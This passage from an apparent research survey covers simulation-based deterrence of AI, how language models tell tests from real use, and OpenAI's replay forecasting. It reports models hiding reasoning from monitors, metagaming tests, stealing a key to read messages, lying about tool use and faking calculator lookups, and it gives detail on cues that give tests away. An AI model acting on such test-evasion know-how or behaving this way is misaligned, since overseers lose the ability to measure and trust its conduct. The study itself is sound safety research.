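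Soares doubts that successful civilisations are common enough for this to work. If humanity needed 75 lucky coin tosses in a row to succeed, its chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the few survivors could hardly secure a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, some of which were better prepared, and not only our chances from here. A commenter objected that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which young AIs did as they pleased and prospered. If it ran enough of them, a young AI would think it more likely that its simulator was on its side.

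The offer also depends on a promise that nobody can enforce. People who have survived the arrival of superintelligence may see no reason to spend planets on strangers in less fortunate worlds. Matolcsi hopes some would feel bound by what they had said while they were still afraid. One commenter argued that an AI should accept the deal even if it thought the promise had only an even chance of being kept. At ten planets for one, an even chance raises the threshold from 9% to about 17%.

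An AI that takes imagined simulators seriously can also be manipulated by less friendly ones. *Safety Cases* describes how a misaligned AI might threaten to simulate millions of copies of a well-behaved AI in its present situation and punish every copy that disobeys. If the well-behaved AI believes the threat and reasons as Elga recommends, it will be almost certain that it is one of the copies.

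*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) identifies a similar danger in AIs that only make predictions. A predictor that is unsure where its data comes from may consider it possible that a future, hostile superintelligence is simulating it to influence its answers. According to the paper, there seems to be no way to lower the probability the model gives to being in a simulation. Developers who used nested simulations would deliberately raise that probability.

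### Simulation Theology

Habdank's proposal, Simulation Theology, tries to imagine simulators who want the right things. In this constructed worldview, a being called the Higher-Level Optimizer runs our universe to train a mind for work in the outside world, as engineers use simulations to train robots. Human lives provide the training data. If humanity died out or stopped producing useful data, the simulation would be worthless, and the Optimizer would have reason to end it along with every AI inside.

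Most of the rules follow from the comparison with training. Habdank assumes a method in which the mind being trained has to generate its own experience. An AI cannot take humanity's place, because its actions are not those of the mind in training. If it forced or manipulated people, their choices would no longer be their own and the data would be corrupt. If it made everyone's life the same, the Optimizer would learn almost nothing new from the data. The AI also could not survive the end of the simulation, since the Optimizer has no use for it outside.

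Habdank's version of the decision rule has an extra term. Let p be the probability that the AI gives to the theology, q the probability that a harmful plan would make the Optimizer intervene or end the simulation, L the value the AI places on the simulation's continuing, and G the plan's expected gain. The AI should drop the plan when

p × q × L > G.

If G is 90, L is 1,000 and p is one half, a q of 10% gives an expected loss of 50, which does not deter the AI, while a q of 20% gives 100, which does. L is the loss from ending the whole simulation. Switching off one AI does not end the simulation, so an AI that reasons this way has no reason to resist being switched off.

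The weak point is q, because human history is full of wars and massacres, and on this theory none of them ended the simulation. Habdank accepts that the Optimizer tolerates some harm, but argues that an AI cannot know where that tolerance ends and should therefore do none. A cautious AI might agree, but a bolder one could take the same history as evidence that causing any harm short of extinction is fairly safe.

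Habdank wants the AI to share the purpose of letting humanity flourish, rather than act from fear alone. The unseen observer and the AI's own stake in the simulation would be further reasons to pursue that purpose. The plan doesn't require lying to the AI. Its developers would tell it that people constructed the worldview, that nobody knows whether the central premise is true, and that it should believe the premise only as far as the evidence allows. This is more honest than faking an AI's memories, but it probably keeps p low, and under Habdank's rule the whole deterrent is proportional to p.

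The worldview could also do harm. An AI might decide that suffering makes good training data, or obey someone who claimed to speak for the Optimizer. Habdank replies to both concerns that nobody inside the simulation can know more than the general direction of the Optimizer's plans, so no message or theory about those plans can justify an act the AI would otherwise refuse. This would give some protection against the threats that *Safety Cases* describes, as long as the AI applied the rule to its own theories as well as to other people's.

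Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology. Habdank proposes comparing nine versions of the same model that differ only in what they were taught. One would learn the full worldview. Others would learn only that someone is always watching, only that human flourishing matters, or an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to alignment. Another would learn the worldview's commitments as plain rules, without any story about a simulation. If the plain rules worked just as well, Habdank would prefer them.

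## Whether current models can tell a test from real use

Cannell's simbox works only if its agents never suspect a test, while the nested simulations work only if the AI can never rule one out. Researchers can't try either plan on a superintelligence, but they have measured how well current language models recognise a test. The results depend heavily on whether researchers ask a model directly, search its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for mentions of testing, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

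### Asking the model

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, put together 746 transcripts of language models at work. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, meaning chats and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and then answers several questions about it, such as whether somebody will probably use the output or evaluators will score it. If v is 1 for an answer that points to a test and 0 for one that points to real use, the transcript's score from K questions is

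P(test) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K.

Four answers out of five for "test" give a score of 0.8.

The researchers measured how well the scores separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones, so later releases would probably score higher. Even 0.76 might be enough for a model trying to misbehave only when it was safe, because it could wait for the few cases that were obviously real.

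The choice of questions affected these figures. Li and colleagues picked the best set of up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts. A fixed set, which an earlier study had chosen to suit one OpenAI model, understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The questions also measure different things. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the motive was to get a task done, but usually also that the transcript came from a test. Both answers can be right, since a benchmark can contain a real task.

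Scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. When six models judged one another's real conversations, they all rated Claude's the most lifelike. The average score, where lower means more lifelike, was 0.41 for Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If a study compares tests of a Gemini model with real conversations written by Claude, part of a judge's apparent ability to recognise tests can therefore come from recognising Gemini.

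Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The question may also suggest to the model that it is being tested. That doesn't affect AUROC if it raises the scores of tests and real conversations equally, but it may raise some more than others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while answering, because the question itself may have suggested the idea.

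### Reading what it writes

Models can recognise testing much more often than they mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, and GPT-5.4 checked the outputs for signs that the model was aware of being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and most of the signs it did find were weak or ambiguous.

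Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was unusual. Anthropic said this did not undermine its view that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to their Python code more often when a task looked like a test. The hints showed that a model had recognised a test even when it didn't mention one. The researchers then resampled the main model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints more often in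 tests, by 7 percentage points, and a smaller model did so by 65 points.

Newer models' written reasoning may reveal even less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning.

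A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested is still useful for comparisons. The developers of the language model Beam counted how often it mentioned testing in their safety tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for both, except in tests where someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. The developers take a higher rate in a test as a sign that the test looks contrived, but they don't assume the model is unaware of being tested when it doesn't mention it.

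### Looking at internal activity

The third method doesn't rely on anything the model writes, but it needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the list for the "evaluator" prompt from the list for the "real user" prompt and averaged the results:

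d = (1/16) × Σ (activity for real user − activity for evaluator).

They scaled d to a length of one. To classify a new prompt, they multiplied the model's activity on it by d, number by number, and added up the products. A high total means that this activity resembles the model's activity when told that a user is real.

They then tried this on 100 real chat prompts and 100 prompts from the honesty test, repeating the trial with ten different samples. In all six models, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7, though some layers did worse than chance. The internal scores were barely correlated with what the models wrote (0.19 at most), and for four of the six models a random direction did better. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, the model mentioned testing more often, so the direction does seem related to the idea of a test.

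In the Olmo models, whose developers also publish earlier versions, the distinction was already there before post-training. It became clearer when the developers trained the models on example conversations, and then stayed about the same. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) measured internal signals of this kind in 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that the signals grew steadily with model size.

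A classifier that separates exam questions from chat may be detecting their format rather than a belief about being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly controlled the format and type of the prompts and found that the classifiers responded mainly to the structured layout of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring awareness and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A model that does well when asked about transcripts may therefore show little sign of awareness by another measure.

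### What gives a test away

Small models rely mostly on how a prompt looks. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify 400 prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers, then used a larger model to sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned either the format, such as multiple choice, or artificial details, such as a made-up website. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned memory of the benchmark or the prompt's inferred purpose.

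The researchers also measured which parts of a prompt most affected the verdict. In the smaller of two related models, 5% of the words and word fragments accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with 45% of the signal in the larger one. Removing a few telltale phrases should therefore work better on small models. On average, rewriting the prompts changed the verdict from "test" to "real use" in 48% of cases, and in about 70% when the model's internal activity was altered too. The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and the trend has been observed only in small models. If it continues, developers of large models will need to make test situations believable as well as tidy the formatting.

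A simulated situation can be unbelievable because of its task or its surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for the British government's AI Security Institute. They tested models in a simulated workplace, as research assistants inside an AI company. A second model played the users and made up the results of the assistant's commands. Without guidance, this second model tends to invent suspiciously convenient tools, so the team copied the tools and message format of Claude Code, Anthropic's real coding assistant.

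They then took tasks that the institute's own staff had given Claude Code and ran them again in the simulated workplace, so that only the surroundings changed. When models saw one real and one simulated transcript and had to say which was the test, most did worse than chance. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model wrote its own simulated ones. The other models could therefore have used differences in style to tell the transcripts apart, but they still mostly failed.

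The same workplace was much less convincing when the task was suspicious. In the institute's main scenarios, a company asks the model to help with safety research, such as making an AI (sometimes the model itself) less inclined to preserve itself, and the model can secretly do the work badly. Models could tell these scenarios from real use, often because they noticed that the stakes were unusually high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. None of the four models tested sabotaged the research, but Souly and colleagues warn that a model might do so only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

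*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reached a similar conclusion about open-weight models, whose awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. So did *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), in which six models controlled a simulated robot arm in a laboratory and a kitchen. Each instruction was ordinary but dangerous in that setting, such as lighting a candle under a curtain. In early versions, models often suspected a test when the dangerous instruction came first, so Alt gave them one or two harmless tasks before it. The models rarely remarked that the camera images did not look like photographs.

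This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a simulated village, since rough scenery may matter less than a badly timed temptation. But the purpose of the test is to present temptations, and an agent that had the concept of a test would surely suspect one in Cannell's final trial, however good the scenery was.

Souly and colleagues think some suspicion of this kind is unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work. They add that it does no harm if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in reality, since it would then behave the same way in both. That holds for a single decision, but a model that did the job every day for a year would have time to conclude that it was real, and might then behave differently from how it did in the test.

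### Whether suspicion changes conduct

Several experiments have directly changed a model's suspicion that it is being tested and measured the effect on its behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), named after people's tendency to behave differently when observed, found that such changes significantly affected safety, though the effect varied between models. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal features connected with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned testing far less often and misbehaved more.

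Such results suggest that suspicion was making the model behave better. However, suppressing suspicion could also make a model less wary of harmful requests, whether or not it thinks they are tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites evidence that changes meant to suppress awareness of being tested overlap with the model's idea of what the user intends, and that unrelated changes can sometimes work as well.

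Their own experiment shows that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the 55 harmful requests that drew the most suspicion and ran each one 500 times. They then sorted the runs by what the model wrote about testing in its chain of thought.

| What the model wrote about testing | Share of runs | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
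| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unstated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some of this gap may come from the requests themselves, because an obviously dangerous one could prompt both suspicion and refusal. To check, the researchers took runs without any mention of testing, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a sentence of suspicion, and let the model continue. Ten of the 11 sentences they tried moved the model in the direction they had predicted. The largest difference they highlight, between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, was 21.9 percentage points. They conclude that a model refuses less if it thinks its abilities are being tested than if it thinks its safety is. Their results section states the opposite direction, but their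 abstract and discussion both support this reading. The experiment doesn't show how either kind of suspicion compares with real use.

Those runs also give a rough idea of how much suspicion can distort a result. Qwen complied with 55.3% of the requests over all the runs, and with 65.3% in the runs where it stated no suspicion. If suspicion explains the whole difference, and Qwen had no unstated suspicion in the latter runs, the test made the model look ten percentage points safer than it was. The effect would probably be smaller on requests that arouse less suspicion.

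The robot experiment gives less clear evidence of the same pattern. Where Alt could read the models' reasoning, that reasoning suggested they suspected a test in 19% of the dangerous episodes that needed only a single answer, and in 6% of those where the model controlled a robot step by step. For each of the three open-weight models, episodes with suspicion were less often unsafe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicion, and 24% of its episodes with suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without.

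But this model was unsafe in only 1% or 2% of episodes when it advised in a chat, and in 80% when it controlled the simulated arm. If its suspicion was also concentrated in the single-answer episodes, part of the difference between 24% and 39% comes from the setting. Moving from chat to robot control mattered more than suspicion did. Three models whose weights are not public showed no such increase, and their reasoning was too incomplete to show much about suspicion.

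In one episode, an operator asked DeepSeek to add bleach to hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. The model recognised the danger and wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. Alt concludes that awareness did not consistently influence outcomes.

The model had identified the test but misjudged what the testers wanted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes the same mistake in alignment tests, where a model may recognise the test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. This is an example of what Apollo and OpenAI call metagaming, when a model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines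 the result. A mention of testing in the chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the result is wrong. In the institute's scenarios too, models often said they might be in a test and then carried on as if the work were real.

### How far a test result can be wrong

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases. It recognises 80% of the developers' tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 20% it behaves as it would in reality. The tests then report

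0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 0% = 2%,

a fifth of the true rate. Developers would also need more tests to notice any problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they would need 149 tests instead of 29.

If testers knew that the model recognised 80% of the tests, they could divide the measured 2% by 0.20 to get the true figure, 10%. But they would need to know how often the model recognises a test without being asked, and the methods of measuring this give different results. If they relied on the model's stated suspicion and found it in only 6% of tests, they would correct 2% to about 2.1%, which is still too low by a factor of nearly five. Discarding the runs with stated suspicion has the same weakness, and also tends to remove the most alarming scenarios, where a failure would matter most.

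The model may also suspect a test during real use. Let r be the share of tests in which it suspects one and f the share of real cases in which it does, and suppose that it misbehaves only when it has no suspicion. The rate of misbehaviour in tests is then (1 − r) / (1 − f) times the real rate. If r is 80% and f is 50%, a model that misbehaves in 10% of real cases will misbehave in 4% of tests. If r and f are equal, the test rate matches the real one, however suspicious the model is. It therefore makes sense for Beam's developers to compare r and f, and this is also why some developers now build tests by replaying real conversations. The comparison is less reassuring if the model's unstated suspicions differ more between tests and real use than its stated ones do.

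So far the error has made the model look safer than it is, but it can also go the other way. The published abstract of *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Li and colleagues likewise say that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation won't matter. Suppose that the model still misbehaves in 10% of real cases and recognises 80% of tests, but takes more liberties in the tests it recognises. If it misbehaves in 30% of those, the tests report

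0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 30% = 26%,

more than two and a half times the true rate.

| Misbehaviour in tests the model recognises | Rate the tests report | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 26% | 10% |

The two errors can cancel out. If the model behaved perfectly in half of the tests it recognised and misbehaved in 20% of the other half, the measured rate of misbehaviour in those tests would be exactly 10%. Developers could then change that rate a lot without changing the model, by making their scenarios more solemn or more like a game.

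Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. This was cautious, since the evaluator could not have known whether the tests overstated or understated the model's misbehaviour. Even if they overstated it, a tenth of the real cases would still go wrong, so a developer with a model to release could not safely dismiss the 26% figure as a product of the test. A model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real will also misbehave whenever it mistakes real people for simulated ones, as one did in July 2026.

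## Predicting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can take real conversations people had with an old model and see what a new model would have said, so it doesn't have to invent every test situation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for several versions of ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), then compared their forecasts with how the new models behaved in real use. This is the most direct check so far of whether behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour outside it.

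### Letting the new model write the next reply

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the old model. They pick one of the users' messages at random, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply. If someone has spent four messages planning a trip and asks in the fifth whether the hotel has a lift, the new model is given all five messages and the old model's four answers, and replies as if it had written those answers itself.

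An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, another model with fixed instructions counts the replies that show it. Let r(new → old) be the share of such replies when the new model continues the old model's conversations, and r(new) the share once the new model is in use. The forecast is simply

r(new) ≈ r(new → old).

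After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and see how far off they were.

Replay takes its situations from real conversations that are a few months old, unlike Kalai's generated worlds, but it tests a finished model rather than a training procedure.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply better to ordinary chat than to office work. The 20 categories of misbehaviour ranged from hateful content and help with violent crime to inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

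### How good the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts for this, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They cover nine of the 20 categories. Across the three changes of model, there were 13 cases in which the real rate for one of these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the right direction for 84% of such changes.

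The comparison slightly overstates replay's advantage over the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, and the researchers counted the resulting ties as misses. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay was right in eight of 14 cases and the hard prompts in nine, so neither was much better than chance.

Replay also gives an actual rate. The researchers measured its error as

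error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast),

so a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate is 10. That was also the median error, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five.

The most careful test was of GPT-5.4, for which the team publicly registered its forecasts and froze them before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

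| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, misstatements about tools, such as inventing a search result, became three times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and replay predicted this almost exactly. Someone who assumed the two models would behave alike would have missed the increase.

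Overall, however, replay did not beat that assumption. To compare the two, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty. If K of N real replies misbehaved and the forecast rate was p, the penalty per reply was

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is high when the forecast made the real count surprising. Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. A few categories decided this. By the figures Williams and colleagues publish, leaving out fabricated facts would have put replay ahead, and leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

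Replay did better on larger changes, which matter more. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is largely expected, since a forecast with some error will usually be less accurate than assuming no change when little has changed. But the developers don't know beforehand which categories will change more.

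Replay had a lower penalty than the hard prompts in six of nine categories. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results. They also didn't finish all their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, made the simulation more realistic after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set didn't beat the assumption of no change either.

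### One bad miss and one good catch

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had looked something up. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was also well below GPT-5.2's rate, so a developer relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved when the rate was about to triple. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

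Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that replay can find new behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, their audit detected it, although the older model had never done it in those conversations. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no kind of misbehaviour that the list had missed. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in an audit of this size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assume that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. If so, it would almost certainly have found any new behaviour with at least that rate, but so far they have tested its sensitivity on only one fairly common behaviour.

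### Old conversations or a faulty copy

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Since these are the kind of conversations people have with GPT-5.4, any gap between the result and its real rate must come mainly from the simulation. Any difference between this result and the one from GPT-5.2's conversations must come from the conversations.

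Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 30, replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's gives 12. The simulation understates the rate by a factor of 3, and using the old conversations raises the result by a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 2.5.

The simulation caused larger errors than the use of old conversations. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the models through different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search in March doesn't return what it returned in January. This affects predictions of calculator hacking, which depends on what the model does with a browser.

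Old conversations still cause some error. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

It has been difficult to tell how much the corrections helped. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a median error of 1.5 for a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations, and some of the errors were too large to be due to chance. The company also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. A drawback of improving the method is that each major change means starting a new record of successes and failures.

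### Simulating the tools

In ordinary chat, the conversation contains most of what the model needs, but a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and services that have since changed. Rebuilding all of them exactly is usually impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a deleted database.

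Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Without extra help, the second model was unconvincing. A language-model judge, shown the real and simulated endings of a task, mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help. It could see what the tools had returned in the original task, so the same command could get the same result, including any network failure. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood on the day of the task. It could also look up how the same tools had responded in other tasks, and read from live services without changing them. When the simulator had all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly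 the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved in the simulation at rates close to its real ones.

This is impressive, but easiest to achieve when the new model does much what the old one did. The researchers note that the record of the original task helps less if the new model takes a different path. The simulator's answers are least reliable when a model tries something no earlier model has tried, which is where accuracy matters most in a safety test.

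OpenAI has used the method on its later coding models. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, replay suggested that the model would more often take actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real work inside the company showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, though some of the replayed tasks came from people using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the model's behaviour easier to predict.

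OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as severe and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra attempts, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Searching for passwords and keys was one of the few things Astra did more often than Sol.

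Comparing two models in the same simulator is more reliable than forecasting a rate, because many of the simulator's faults affect both models. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so some of the improvement could come from the monitor detecting less of the misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues list the same weakness for their graders.

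### Whether the models noticed

Replay should also be harder to recognise as a test, since a real person wrote every message from the user. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations. It labelled 5.4% of the real ones as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for the replayed ones. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

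The model's reasoning showed the same pattern. It mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of conventional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

For a model that misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, the gap between 5.1% and 5.4% would distort the result by less than 1%. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, a new model continues an old model's conversation and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

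The coding figures are less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which was done by several models. On the same assumption, the gap between Astra's replayed tasks and the original work would make the measured rate of misbehaviour about 9% too low. That is too little to explain why Astra had half as many severe flags as Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer. The error could be larger if a model was suspicious without saying so.

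OpenAI puts more weight on the comparison of endings, in which the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. However, Astra may detect things that Sol does not.

Models sometimes suspect they are being tested for reasons unrelated to replay. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply explained that models tend to mention testing when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last looked at it. This happens in real work too. A simulator that removed every such fault would be less realistic, and it would leave out unexpected tool failures, which often lead models to misbehave.

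### Replay without private data

Only the company that runs a model has its users' recent conversations, so outsiders can't easily repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

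Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replay's prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have completed work, as in the others. Replay predicted these categories poorly because its source conversations barely contained such situations. People in 2023 mostly asked a chatbot short questions, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user.

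### Rare failures and new powers

Each forecast covers a single reply. A coding agent's reply can include a long series of actions, but in chat a single reply leaves out anything that develops over many exchanges, such as a model slowly making someone dependent on it. Early experiments with several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, so OpenAI kept to one.

Replay also misses rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, its chance of appearing in a sample of one million is

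1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If people hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure will happen about ten times a day. Developers would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could instead choose conversations that look likely to cause trouble and correct the estimate for that choice, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but they would have to know roughly what kind of trouble to look for.

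The third limit is that replay only covers situations an earlier model has already faced, and more replay can't overcome this. The researchers warn against taking their results as evidence about a sudden change in what models can do. Suppose the old village AI only kept the accounts and the new one will also hold the key to the granary. The developers can replay every question villagers ever asked about their accounts, but none of those questions was put to an AI with the key. A model that meant to seize the grain could keep the accounts honestly both in replay and after release, so the forecast would be accurate until the model used the key.

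### More realistic inventions

Developers still have to invent the situation when they test a model with powers it has never had, but they can try to make it more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model, the auditor, makes up a scenario and plays both the user and the tools for the model under test.

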